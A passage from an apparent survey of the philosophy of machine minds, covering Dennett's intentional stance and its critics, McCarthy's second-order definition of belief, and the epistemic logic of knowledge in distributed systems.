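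Eliminativism also makes clear what it would mean for mental words to be convenient only for the time being. Quine thought that nobody could do without them in practice, whatever science concluded. Churchland thought that people could, though he allowed that they might keep the old words long after scientists had dropped them, since "old ways die hard". He imagined a future neuroscience that would describe a person's condition as a shape in a space of four or five dimensions, and could approximate that shape well enough to predict behaviour. A spoken sentence would be a projection of the shape, as a shadow is of a solid object. In another scenario, people would exchange brain signals directly and might stop using sentences altogether. He noted that the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain can carry at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken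 English.

He acknowledged that these sketches lacked substance. A replacement would have to be brief as well as accurate before anyone could use it to report what they learned from a glance at a machine or a person. But the two ways of being convenient already have different implications for people who study machines. If "believes" is like "temperature", it makes sense for them to look inside a machine for the condition that makes a given ascription true. If it is like "caloric", they will find no such condition, and would do better to work out new categories from what they do find.

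## Dennett on predictors who do without beliefs, 1981 to 1991

Churchland thought people might turn out to have no beliefs, because neuroscientists might find nothing in the brain that corresponds to them. Dennett held that people have beliefs as long as ascribing beliefs to them predicts what they do, even if no separate part of the brain corresponds to each belief. This view, interpretationism, applies to machines as easily as to people. But it seems to make belief depend on the predictor's limits. If someone could predict people perfectly without ascribing beliefs to them, would people still have beliefs?

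### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the effects of the electrical input through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett called this taking the physical stance. Or the player could follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job, which is the design stance. The third option is to work out which move would be best, given the aims of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make that move. This is the intentional stance, in which one treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' term for states that are about something, as a belief can be about rain.)

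The design and intentional stances are shortcuts, and they are less reliable than the physical stance. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks. One from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly, and the stance may not yield a prediction if several moves are equally good. But Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He wrote that an opponent could refuse to take the intentional stance toward such a computer, but would then have to "accept its checkmates".

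Dennett described the choice of stance as pragmatic, since the same person might take the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. He didn't mind whether people called the computer's states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", because the predictions would be the same. So he was content with what McCarthy later called qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones. But he warned that "information" is not a neutral substitute for "belief". Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language they can't read has information in one sense, but a chess computer must have it in a form it can use.

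Dennett did not think this amounted to a psychology. A theory can't explain rationality by assuming it, and he compared the assumption to a loan. If a theorist says that one part of the brain sends a message to another, something in the theory has to understand the message, and the theorist must eventually explain that part as a mechanism that understands nothing. So even in 1971 he wanted a finished account of how brains work to contain no mental terms.

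### Predictions that only seem to avoid mental words

Skinner, the behaviourist, had already claimed to predict behaviour without mental terms. He put rats in boxes where they could do little except press a bar, and found regular connections between stimuli and bar presses. Dennett argued that these regularities depended on the box. He imagined a mathematician strapped into one and able to move only his head. The mathematician faces a card that reads "How much is seven times five?" and two buttons, marked 34 and 35. After a few electric shocks to his feet, he hears "Answer now!" We can predict that his forehead will press the button marked 35. This prediction describes only a movement, but we make it because we assume that he can multiply and wants the shocks to stop.

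Outside such a box, the movements vary. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. A law about movements would imply that the mouse takes four steps and pokes the air, but we expect it to take a fifth. A follower of Skinner could say that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, rather than a movement. Dennett replied by imagining a man who is trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then shown an optical illusion in which arrowheads make lines look longer or shorter than they are. If the man had learned to respond to actual length, the illusion wouldn't fool him.

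These examples count against one non-mental vocabulary, that of stimuli and responses. They don't show that someone who can calculate the mouse's fifth step from the physics of its brain needs mental vocabulary.

### Nozick's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considered an objection raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of subatomic particles. They know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing price of the stock market, and they never think about brokers or bids. They understand us the way an engineer understands a thermostat, with no need to ascribe beliefs to it. If this means that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat only helps people who understand it less well, then ascribing beliefs to us would seem to help only observers less clever than the Martians.

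In 1971 Dennett had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict its behaviour. He now rejected the view that beliefs are in the eye of the beholder, and admitted that he had sometimes invited that reading. He held that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether their predictions would succeed if they took it is an objective fact. On his revised account, a system is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and it has a particular belief if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of the system.

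This definition does not make everything a believer. We could "predict" that a lectern will stay put by supposing it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But we already knew it would not move, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

Dennett illustrated what the Martians would miss with a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have dialled with another finger or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it, and the market would have continued in much the same way. Dennett argued that if the Martians don't see this, they miss "something perfectly objective". He compared them to someone who doesn't understand how an engine works because they don't realise that various devices could serve as its spark plug.

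He then imagined a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including how the car slows at a junction five miles off and so avoids a collision. The Earthling's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knows nothing about the junction or the other car.

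A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian would have calculated the Earthling's words too, and so would not be surprised by them. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about it. His reply seems too strong for a single case, because the Martian could trace how the caller's brain produced both the telephone call and the journey. But it could not learn from one such calculation why Earthlings keep producing true sentences from so little information, with different callers, routes and dinners.

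Dennett also pointed out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concluded that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate must think of themselves as having beliefs and desires, though they might fail to notice that we have them too. He referred readers to the philosopher Stuart Hampshire for the argument. If the argument is sound, Nozick's Martians must have some mental concepts, though a machine that merely printed the future positions of particles could have none.

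### If the Martians compute every alternative

Dennett's example of the share order depends on what the Martians "do not see". But perfect physicists could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger. They could run a million variations and find that the market did the same in nearly all of them. It is unclear what they would still not know.

McCarthy suggested an answer in his notes on Dennett's 1987 book, *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1990). He thought that science aims at more than prediction, and that people often miss this. Someone could predict the paths of the planets to any accuracy, for any length of time, and still not know that energy and momentum are conserved. We also want to make general statements about people, for example that nothing we say will convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5. Calculating that person's response to a million different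 arguments would not establish this.

The conservation laws are physical, though, so McCarthy's example shows that prediction isn't enough, but not that anyone needs mental words. The Martians might find a general statement of their own, for example by defining "K-movements" as all the movements that lead to the purchase of 500 shares. It would then be true by definition that K-movements lead to the purchase. To predict K-movements in general terms, they would also have to group the brain states that produce them. The same news about General Motors leads one broker to buy and another to sell. The effects of one group of states would therefore depend on which other states were present, much as the effects of a belief depend on what a person wants. Once the Martians had worked this out, they would have found the pattern Dennett described and given it new names.

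So Dennett's answer works against Martians who have only a stock of separate calculations. They can deduce every event without mental terms, but they lack a generalisation, so they need those terms, or terms with the same structure, to explain events. Someone who agrees with Lugg that any deduction from the laws explains will say that the Martians lack only a convenience.

### When a pattern is real

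In 1991 Dennett used six pictures, A to F, to explain what he meant by a pattern that is there whether or not anyone sees it. Each started as ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, which made five black squares. He then added a different amount of random noise to each picture, except that A and C both have 25%. D is nearly perfect, and F is so noisy that nobody can see the squares.

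A sender can transmit any of these pictures as a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits (yes-or-no digits). For D, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of that description.

The saving depends on the noise. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs 90 bits for the exceptions, plus a short description of the squares. If 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions this way would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits in the bit map. A more efficient code can record them in about 730 bits, so the squares in A and C are real by this test, though the saving is modest. Describing F in terms of squares saves nothing, so Dennett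 denied that F has the pattern, although the same program produced it.

The test does not depend on what a particular observer can see. If someone converts B into hexadecimal (base-16 notation), people will no longer notice any squares, but the shorter description still exists. Likewise, if a description of people in terms of beliefs is shorter than a record of what they do, it is still shorter even if no Martian ever looks for it.

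More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the colour of the next dot using only the squares, and accepts frequent losses. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and loses only 5% of the time, but needs much longer to work out each bet. Jones can place more bets and may get just as rich. Dennett used this trade-off against Churchland, arguing that neuroscientists would no doubt predict some of what is noise from the intentional stance, but that people would have little reason to switch to their description if it were hardly shorter than a complete record of the brain.

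### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's next example comes from the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which McCarthy had imagined his robots. A general-purpose computer in the grid could play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing computer of this kind would need about ten trillion cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across and would look like nothing but haze to anyone far enough away to see all of it.

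Someone who knew the rule and the state of every cell could calculate the next move exactly. By Dennett's estimate, this would mean updating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or around a billion billion updates. They could also predict the move by tracking gliders, which are small groups of cells that travel across the grid, or the symbols and states of the computer the gliders make up. By far the quickest method is to work out a good move for white. This sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift into the machine and break it.

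The chess description is better only for someone who wants to know about the moves. The starting grid and the rule together imply everything that will happen, without noise, and are much shorter than a record of every step. By Dennett's test, that physical pattern is real too, and someone who cares about individual cells should prefer it. The chess description is shorter still because it leaves out nearly all the cells. A programmer could also say that the machine "selects high-scoring moves", without mentioning wants, but as Dennett had said in 1971, the choice of label would not change the predictions.

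A predictive pattern in behaviour also does not show what is going on inside. Dennett illustrated this with another set of pictures, in which he scattered black dots around five positions to make bars with blurred edges. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority, which sharpened the edges. The result looks much like the earlier pictures, although the program never printed clean bars and then added noise. For Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought that was possible but not required. He thought even the small network of Ramsey and colleagues, in which nobody could find separate beliefs, could be part of a system that has beliefs.

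### Two interpretations of Ella

If beliefs are patterns in noisy data, two interpreters may find different ones. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones each ascribe a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree, and each predicts her well. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve his interpretation. They may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. Whoever is wrong can treat the error as noise, just as the other did after wrongly predicting what she would order in a restaurant. Dennett held that there need be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

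Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison made the disagreement look too harmless, because rival interpretations, unlike temperature scales, can lead people to make different predictions. He agreed that Ella's brain would show what she was about to do, at least in the last moments before she acted, but anyone who consults it has moved to the design or physical stance. Evidence that briefly favoured one interpreter would not show that the other's interpretation was worse overall.

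Ten years earlier Dennett had called radically different interpretations of a person "practically negligible". He cited McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. The two claims are compatible, because the interpretations of Ella agree on almost everything. But the comparison implies that the simplest systems leave the most room for alternatives. As Dennett pointed out, a thermostat's mechanism could also control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature. Whether "it believes the room is cold" is true of such a machine depends on how someone has connected it.

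### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy responded to Dennett's essay in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), two years before the essay appeared in print. He suggested that Dennett's justification for using mental terms was "overly pragmatist". He wanted Dennett to go beyond successful predictions and analyse how a system physically represents its beliefs, and why people often don't need to know the details. He added that most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that people think with their livers.

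McCarthy also thought that Dennett required a system to have too complete a mind before ascribing beliefs to it. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing both beliefs and desires to a system and assuming that it acts rationally on them. McCarthy was not convinced that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals. He suspected that Dennett had set strict criteria to win over behaviourists, and he compared those criteria to a number system that leaves out 0 and 1, a comparison he also used against Searle.

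Dennett was strict because one can't predict behavior from a belief without also assuming a desire. But this applies only to people who predict from rationality alone. An operator who knows that McCarthy's time-sharing system refuses jobs from anyone it believes to be over quota can predict a refusal without considering what the system wants.

McCarthy also doubted that the stances are as separate as Dennett made them. The intentional stance might be a kind of design stance, because a system that didn't use its information sensibly would not achieve its goals. People also don't always need physics to predict how a faulty system will behave. Someone who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Similarly, we can often predict people's mistakes from their false beliefs, or from their stubborn pursuit of a lesser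 goal that conflicts with their main one.

### People who get things wrong

Stich also used ordinary mistakes to criticize Dennett. Dennett begins by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and then revises this assumption downward as necessary. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprinted essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) argued that a concept of belief built on this ideal can't describe ordinary errors. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer naturally concludes that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

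In Stich's example, a safety engineer named Oscar allowed an operation that caused an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody could have derived it until six months later, when a mathematician proved the necessary theorem. We would say that Oscar didn't believe the equation and was not to blame, although an ideally rational system with his data would have believed it.

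Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The first keeps the ideal and says that when people are irrational, we stop ascribing beliefs and move to the design stance. Dennett had written in 1971 that this is roughly how we treat the insane. Stich answered that we have no difficulty describing a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. The second reply allows for imperfect systems, which draw only some of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. Dennett hesitated over it, and once compared fixing a permitted level of error to adding a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn from experience how others go wrong, but insisted that this knowledge is added to a framework of rationality.

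Dennett had also argued that evolution makes people largely rational, because beliefs are useful only if they are mostly true. Stich pointed out that false beliefs can be useful too. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will reject a lot of harmless food, but it is less likely to be poisoned.

The later account of patterns partly answers Stich's objection, because it lets an interpreter treat the boy's error as noise. But the error isn't random, since we can predict that he will do worse with larger sums and explain this by what he has and hasn't learned. Dennett could say that including the boy's weakness in arithmetic makes the description longer but less noisy, like Brown's bets on the dots. That amounts to accepting the second reply.

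Stich proposed that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. On his account, saying that someone believes something means that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. This explains why we can readily describe the beliefs of people who make familiar mistakes but hardly know what to say about someone whose reasoning is bizarre. It also implies that mental terms will fit a machine poorly if its errors are very unlike ours, even if it makes few of them.

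Stich raised a further problem with treating successful prediction as sufficient for belief. Dennett had conceded that if some people turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled remotely, this would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. Stich asked why it should, since the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as ever. He concluded that the ordinary concept of belief includes some requirement about what causes the behaviour, which Dennett's definition leaves out.

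### Bennett's demand for unity

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with much of Dennett's view but wanted a stricter test for ascribing beliefs. He asked why we should also explain an animal's behaviour by thoughts and wants if we can explain it chemically. Bennett thought that Dennett sometimes answered that we don't know the chemistry, and sometimes wrote as if no justification were needed. Bennett himself held that mental terms are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

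Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe everything it does by linking one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal runs, swims or climbs after food, guided sometimes by smells and sometimes by sounds. These occasions are alike in that the animal could do something likely to bring it food, and did it. We can't describe them as a group without mentioning food, so we are entitled to say that the animal wants food and thinks it knows how to get it.

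Bennett used the same method to identify false beliefs. An animal snaps at flies and sometimes at windblown bits of bark. It may be mistaking the bark for flies, or it may want anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for them.

A thermostat fails Bennett's test because a single mechanism links one kind of input to one kind of output. McCarthy ascribed the same three beliefs to all thermostats, but the unity he had in mind was across many devices, whereas Bennett required variety in the behaviour of a single one.

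In his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett wrote that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of automatic responses joined by "or". He saw only differences of degree between simple systems and those Bennett counted as genuine believers. He also accepted that we can always, in principle, avoid mental terms and settle for describing the physical mechanism.

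But the shorthand and the list do not support the same predictions. Bennett asked what we should expect if an animal we have seen run, swim and climb for food can now get it only by digging. A list of observed responses doesn't include digging. If we know the animal learns from experience how to get food, or that its ancestors survived because they were good at getting it, we have some reason to expect it to dig. Dennett agreed that evolution and learning can justify such expectations, though he didn't think this marks a sharp boundary between real believers and everything else.

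## Defining belief and knowledge over machine states, 1979 to 2013

Under Dennett's account, people should look for the interpretation that best predicts a system, but the account doesn't include a method for working out what a machine believes or knows from its state. McCarthy tried to supply one for belief in 1979, and in the 1980s other computer scientists found an exact definition of knowledge for networks of machines. Once a mental word has an exact definition, people can replace the word with the definition and check what they lose.

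### Davidson's artificial man

Davidson had already argued that belief could not be defined in physical terms. In *The Material Mind* (1973), he imagined that scientists understood the physics of the human brain completely and had used it to build an artificial man, Art, who behaves like anyone else. Davidson held that even though they could describe everything inside Art in physical terms, they would still have no physical definition of believing that the roof leaks. Whenever Art's beliefs change, something physical in him changes too, but it need not be the same sort of change each time.

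Davidson concluded that no law could match mental and physical descriptions term by term, mainly because we use different standards to decide when each applies. If Art puts a saucepan under a stain on the ceiling, we say he believes the roof leaks because we also suppose that he wants a dry floor and knows what saucepans do. If he then insists that the roof is sound, we revise several of these ascriptions together so that he still seems fairly consistent and sensible. Physicists don't consider whether a voltage would be sensible when they assign it to a neuron.

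The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, accepted Davidson's conclusion but not his argument for it. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) complained that "nothing is proved in detail". Davidson often compared mental terms with truth in a formal language, but Tarski had supplied an explicit theory of truth, and nobody had supplied one for belief.

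Suppes also thought that Davidson underrated psychology's own laws. In one model of how children learn a mathematical concept, a child either has learned it or has not, and a child who has not learns it on each trial with probability c. Before learning, the child guesses correctly with probability p; afterwards every answer is right. The chance of a correct answer on trial n is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹. With p at one half and c at 0.2, it rises from 50% on the first trial to 74% on the fourth and 93% on the tenth. The law is exact, even though nobody can observe the moment of learning or define the learned state physically. If Suppes is right, a science can use a mental term in exact laws without a physical definition of it.

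McCarthy divided Davidson's claim into two parts. He thought the first part was true for reasons unrelated to minds. Engineers can build any information-processing system out of relays, neurons or gates, so physics doesn't determine which such systems exist. In that sense, he wrote, "computer science is no more reducible to physics than is psychology". The second part is that nobody could define Art's mental states even in terms of the logical elements he is made of. McCarthy took Davidson's arguments to show that one kind of definition is impossible, and he proposed another.

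### Judging a whole scheme of ascription

A predicate B(s, p), true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p, is easy to define for a single machine of known design. For the first version of the twenty-cell machine, B holds between a state and "the quota is used up" if cell 7 contains 1. But that definition is useless for any other machine. A general definition would define a predicate B(W, M, s, p) for every machine M in every world W. McCarthy didn't see how to give one and thought it impossible, though he had no proof.

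"Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (McCarthy, 1979) proposes to define β(W, M, B), which is true when the predicate B is a good scheme for ascribing beliefs to machine M in world W. The definition is second-order because β takes a predicate as an argument. "Good" means that the scheme agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so a good scheme can ascribe false beliefs. We choose the language of the sentences p that express these beliefs for our own convenience. A dog or a thermostat doesn't have to contain any sentences, and we could describe its beliefs in French.

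McCarthy's criteria for a good scheme were roughly these:

- The beliefs in each state include enough of the obvious consequences of the others.
- Beliefs change in a reasonable way and not too quickly. New ones follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive through the machine's inputs as messages or observations.
- The beliefs are as consistent as possible, although we sometimes have to ascribe contradictory beliefs to machines and people.
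- Some beliefs may have the form "It would be good if ...", and these count as goals. The more of the machine's behaviour consists of doing what it believes will achieve its goals, the better the scheme.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- Of two schemes that account for the same behaviour and the same internal changes, the one with fewer and more stable beliefs is better. A scheme that fits a family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

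He added that we will sometimes want to ascribe to the machine beliefs about its own beliefs, such as the belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.

Several schemes might do reasonably well. McCarthy therefore said that a machine believes p in state s if all the reasonably good schemes say so. In symbols, M believes p in s if and only if

∀B [β(W, M, B) → B(s, p)].

This is a general definition of belief after all, but it makes a claim about all schemes, not only about states. McCarthy admitted that β can't guarantee that any scheme passes. If none does, the formula is true of every sentence, so the machine counts as believing everything. Carnap had found the same fault in definitions like the one of the rat that expects food. Requiring at least one scheme to pass fixes McCarthy's definition.

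Second-order logic can define some concepts that first-order logic can't, such as "ancestor". No first-order formula built from "is a parent of" defines it, because any one formula can reach back only a limited number of generations. The logician Gottlob Frege defined it in the nineteenth century in terms of properties: your ancestors are the people who have every property that your parents have and that always passes from a person to that person's parents. McCarthy conjectured that many philosophical arguments against reducing mental concepts to physics would turn out to be sketches of proofs that those concepts need second-order definitions, but he gave no such proof for belief.

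Davidson might not have objected to much of this. McCarthy's criteria of consistency, sensible change and rational action are close to the standards Davidson said have no counterpart in physics, and McCarthy put them into the definition instead of looking for a counterpart. But the criteria use words such as "reasonable", "goal" and "lying". McCarthy thought beliefs and goals might need a joint definition, as in Lewis's method, and that the criteria would become somewhat more precise but should stay rather vague. His method makes "believes" dispensable by definition only if somebody can state the finished criteria without mental words.

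### A porch lamp and its rival beliefs

A porch lamp, for example, might have two memory cells. The first holds 1 when a light sensor gives a low reading, and the second holds 1 when a motion sensor detects movement. The lamp is on when both cells hold 1 and off in the other three states.

An obvious scheme uses the first cell to ascribe the belief "It is dark" or "It is light", and the second to ascribe "Someone is at the door" or "No one is at the door". It also ascribes the goal "It would be good if nobody had to stand at the door in the dark". These beliefs are consistent and come from observation, and the lamp lights exactly when it believes its goal requires it. When both cells hold 1, the scheme should probably include the obvious consequence "Someone is at the door in the dark".

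The criterion of economy rules out a scheme in which the lamp also believes, in every state, that Paris is the capital of France. It doesn't reduce the scheme to the single belief "Someone is at the door in the dark", because McCarthy wanted to explain internal changes as well as behaviour, and that belief alone wouldn't explain why the first cell changes at dusk when the porch is empty. If we dropped that belief and kept the two it follows from, the scheme would be more economical and explain just as much, but it would do worse on the criterion of obvious consequences. McCarthy gave no rule for weighing one criterion against another.

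We can also reverse every belief. The lamp then believes at night that it is light, and when someone arrives it believes that no one is there. Its goal is to burn whenever the porch is bright and empty. This scheme is as consistent and economical as the first, and it makes the lamp just as rational. The lamp's beliefs are always false, but McCarthy allowed false beliefs. The scheme does conflict with his requirement that the information for an observation should come in through the machine's inputs. At dusk the sensor delivers the information that it is dark, not that it is light. To apply this requirement we have to look at the lamp's surroundings, which is why W appears in β(W, M, B).

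A third scheme, which is harder to reject, ascribes to the lamp the beliefs "The light reading is low" and "The motion sensor is active", and the goal that it should be on when both are true. If someone puts tape over the light sensor at noon, the lamp falsely believes that it is dark under the first scheme, but correctly believes that the reading is low under the third. Both schemes account for everything the lamp does. Since the lamp believes only what all good schemes agree on, if both are good, it believes neither that it is dark nor that the reading is low.

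McCarthy's preference for schemes that cover a family of machines may break the tie. "It is dark" and "Someone is at the door" would also fit a porch lamp that used a clock and a pressure mat, whereas beliefs about light readings wouldn't. But we choose the family. If we were interested in wildlife cameras with the same two sensors as the original lamp, the third scheme would cover both devices and the first wouldn't, since a wildlife camera has no door.

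McCarthy expected such ambiguities to matter only for very simple systems, as his comparison with codebreaking implies. He argued that if radically different schemes for ascribing beliefs often met his criteria for systems of practical interest, we would notice the same thing with our acquaintances and be unable to settle what they believe. He did see a risk for programs that reason with stored sentences. We would be "somewhat embarrassed", he wrote, if a scheme entirely different from the sentences the programmers had put in met his criteria equally well.

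### Words that belong to a rough theory

McCarthy used his other method of definition for mental terms that involve "what if" questions. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. But it isn't obvious how to decide what the machine would have done with different intentions.

Suppose the porch lamp is on, and someone says that it wouldn't have lit if it hadn't believed it was dark. In the description with two cells, this is easy to check by changing the first cell to 0 and leaving the second alone, which gives a state where the lamp is off. In the physical world, no single change corresponds to this. The sun might have been up, someone might have shone a torch at the sensor, or a wire might have broken. A bright torch might also have made the visitor step back out of range.

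McCarthy held that a sentence about what would happen if one quantity were different has a definite meaning inside a theory whose quantities can vary separately. In his example, a theory has three such quantities, x, y and z, all equal to 1, and a fourth, u, that depends on them and equals 3. Under the theory, u is 5 when x is 2 and y and z stay at 1, so it is true within the theory that if x were 2, u would be 5. Someone could object that in reality y would have become 3 as well, and u might have had some other value. McCarthy's answer was that the sentence still has its meaning within the theory, and that people who prefer the theory strongly enough take that meaning as the meaning for the world.

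He thought people ordinarily use such sentences this way. For example, one ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames the student for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can do this because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a complete alternative world in which the student skied differently.

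McCarthy supposed a detailed theory and a rough one, each with its own states. The rough theory applies to only some of the detailed states, each of which corresponds to a rough state. Some quantities agree between the two theories, but the rough one may also have quantities with no counterpart in the detailed one. McCarthy thought deliberate action might be one of these. Such a concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely", because people look for it among the detailed states. He treated freedom similarly. When a machine does X because it believes "I should do X now", the action is free, relative to a theory of its beliefs, if changing that belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it.

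On this view, some mental words are required by definition, since no sentence about the detailed states is equivalent to "it acted deliberately". But McCarthy gave the same status to the ski instructor's sentence about bent knees, which has no mental words. In both cases, people need a rough theory whose parts can vary one at a time. An engineer who describes the porch lamp by its two cells already has such a theory.

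### What a smoke detector knows

The computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein described two conceptions of what a machine knows. In the usual one in artificial intelligence, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact or can derive one from the sentences it stores. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) contrasted this with an analysis of knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. Under this second conception, a machine can have knowledge without storing any formulas. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) applied it to digital machines in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, starting from individual gates and delays.

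Researchers studying distributed systems, in which separate computers or programs cooperate by exchanging messages, used the same idea. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) called each component a process. A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of every process. A process knows a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every possible global state in which that process has the same local state.

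Take a smoke detector in a warehouse and an alarm panel in an office. The detector goes off when there is a fire and never otherwise. It then sends one message to the panel, which rings if the message arrives, but the line sometimes loses messages. There are three possible global states:

| Fire? | Detector | Panel | Does the detector know there is a fire? | Does the panel know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
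| No | quiet | quiet | No | No |
| Yes | on | quiet | Yes | No |
| Yes | on | ringing | Yes | Yes |

When the detector is on, it knows there is a fire, because it is on only in the second and third states and both include a fire. A quiet panel doesn't know whether there is a fire, because the panel is quiet in the first state, which has no fire, and in the second, which has one. A ringing panel knows that there is a fire and that the detector knows. But the detector never knows that the panel knows, because the detector's state is the same whether or not the message arrived.

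An engineer can replace "the panel knows that there is a fire" with "in every possible global state in which the panel has its present local state, there is a fire". Under this definition, the two sentences mean exactly the same thing, and the second has no mental words. Since "knows" can be replaced this way wherever it occurs, neither the definition nor deduction requires the word here.

The definition covers any process in any system and refers only to global states, a general form that McCarthy thought impossible for belief. This is possible partly because nobody can know something false. Suppose that steam sometimes sets the detector off. Then in some possible states the detector is on, or the panel is ringing, without a fire, so neither device ever knows that there is a fire, even when there is one, although every circuit is the same as before. We would like to say that steam gives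 the panel a false belief. One could define belief by leaving out abnormal states, so that a ringing panel believes there is a fire if there is one in every normal state in which it rings. But which states count as normal depends on what the alarm is for, and deciding that brings back much of the judgment that McCarthy's criteria called for.

Even as a definition of knowledge, this departs from ordinary usage. It obeys the laws of a logic called S5, under which whatever a process knows is true, and the process knows everything that follows from what it knows and, for every fact, whether it knows that fact. A quiet panel therefore knows that it doesn't know whether there is a fire. It also knows every theorem of arithmetic, since these are true in all global states. Fagin and colleagues called this notion of knowledge external. It is meant for the designer who reasons about the system, and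 a process can't use it to answer questions. The claim that the panel knows there are infinitely many primes fails McCarthy's test of legitimacy, though the claim that it knows there is a fire may pass.

Designers learn things from the definition that they could not get from the word alone. Fagin and colleagues described two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob doesn't know that it is. The laws of S5 allow this. But suppose the robots observe their surroundings, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know p, and she would conclude that p is false. Two robots with no information about p would have discovered that it is false just by talking, which can't happen. So p must be true. The same argument holds in every state in which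 Alice has this information, so she knows that p is true. This contradicts the starting point, so these robots can never be in the situation described.

The combination that was impossible before is possible for other robots. Let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is up", and suppose Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is up, but Alice doesn't. She does know that if it were down, Bob couldn't tell a dead line from her silence. The earlier argument fails here because a message from Bob could not have reached her on a dead line. Robots that forget can get into the same situation. Some of the laws of "knows" therefore depend on a system's memory and communication, and a designer has to know about both to find out which laws hold.

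### Saying that everybody knows

A designer often wants every process in a group to know something, and may also want each process to know that the others know it. Logicians write K₁p for "process 1 knows that p". *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines Ep, "everyone in the group knows that p", as an abbreviation. For three processes it stands for K₁p ∧ K₂p ∧ K₃p, so any statement that uses E can be rewritten without it.

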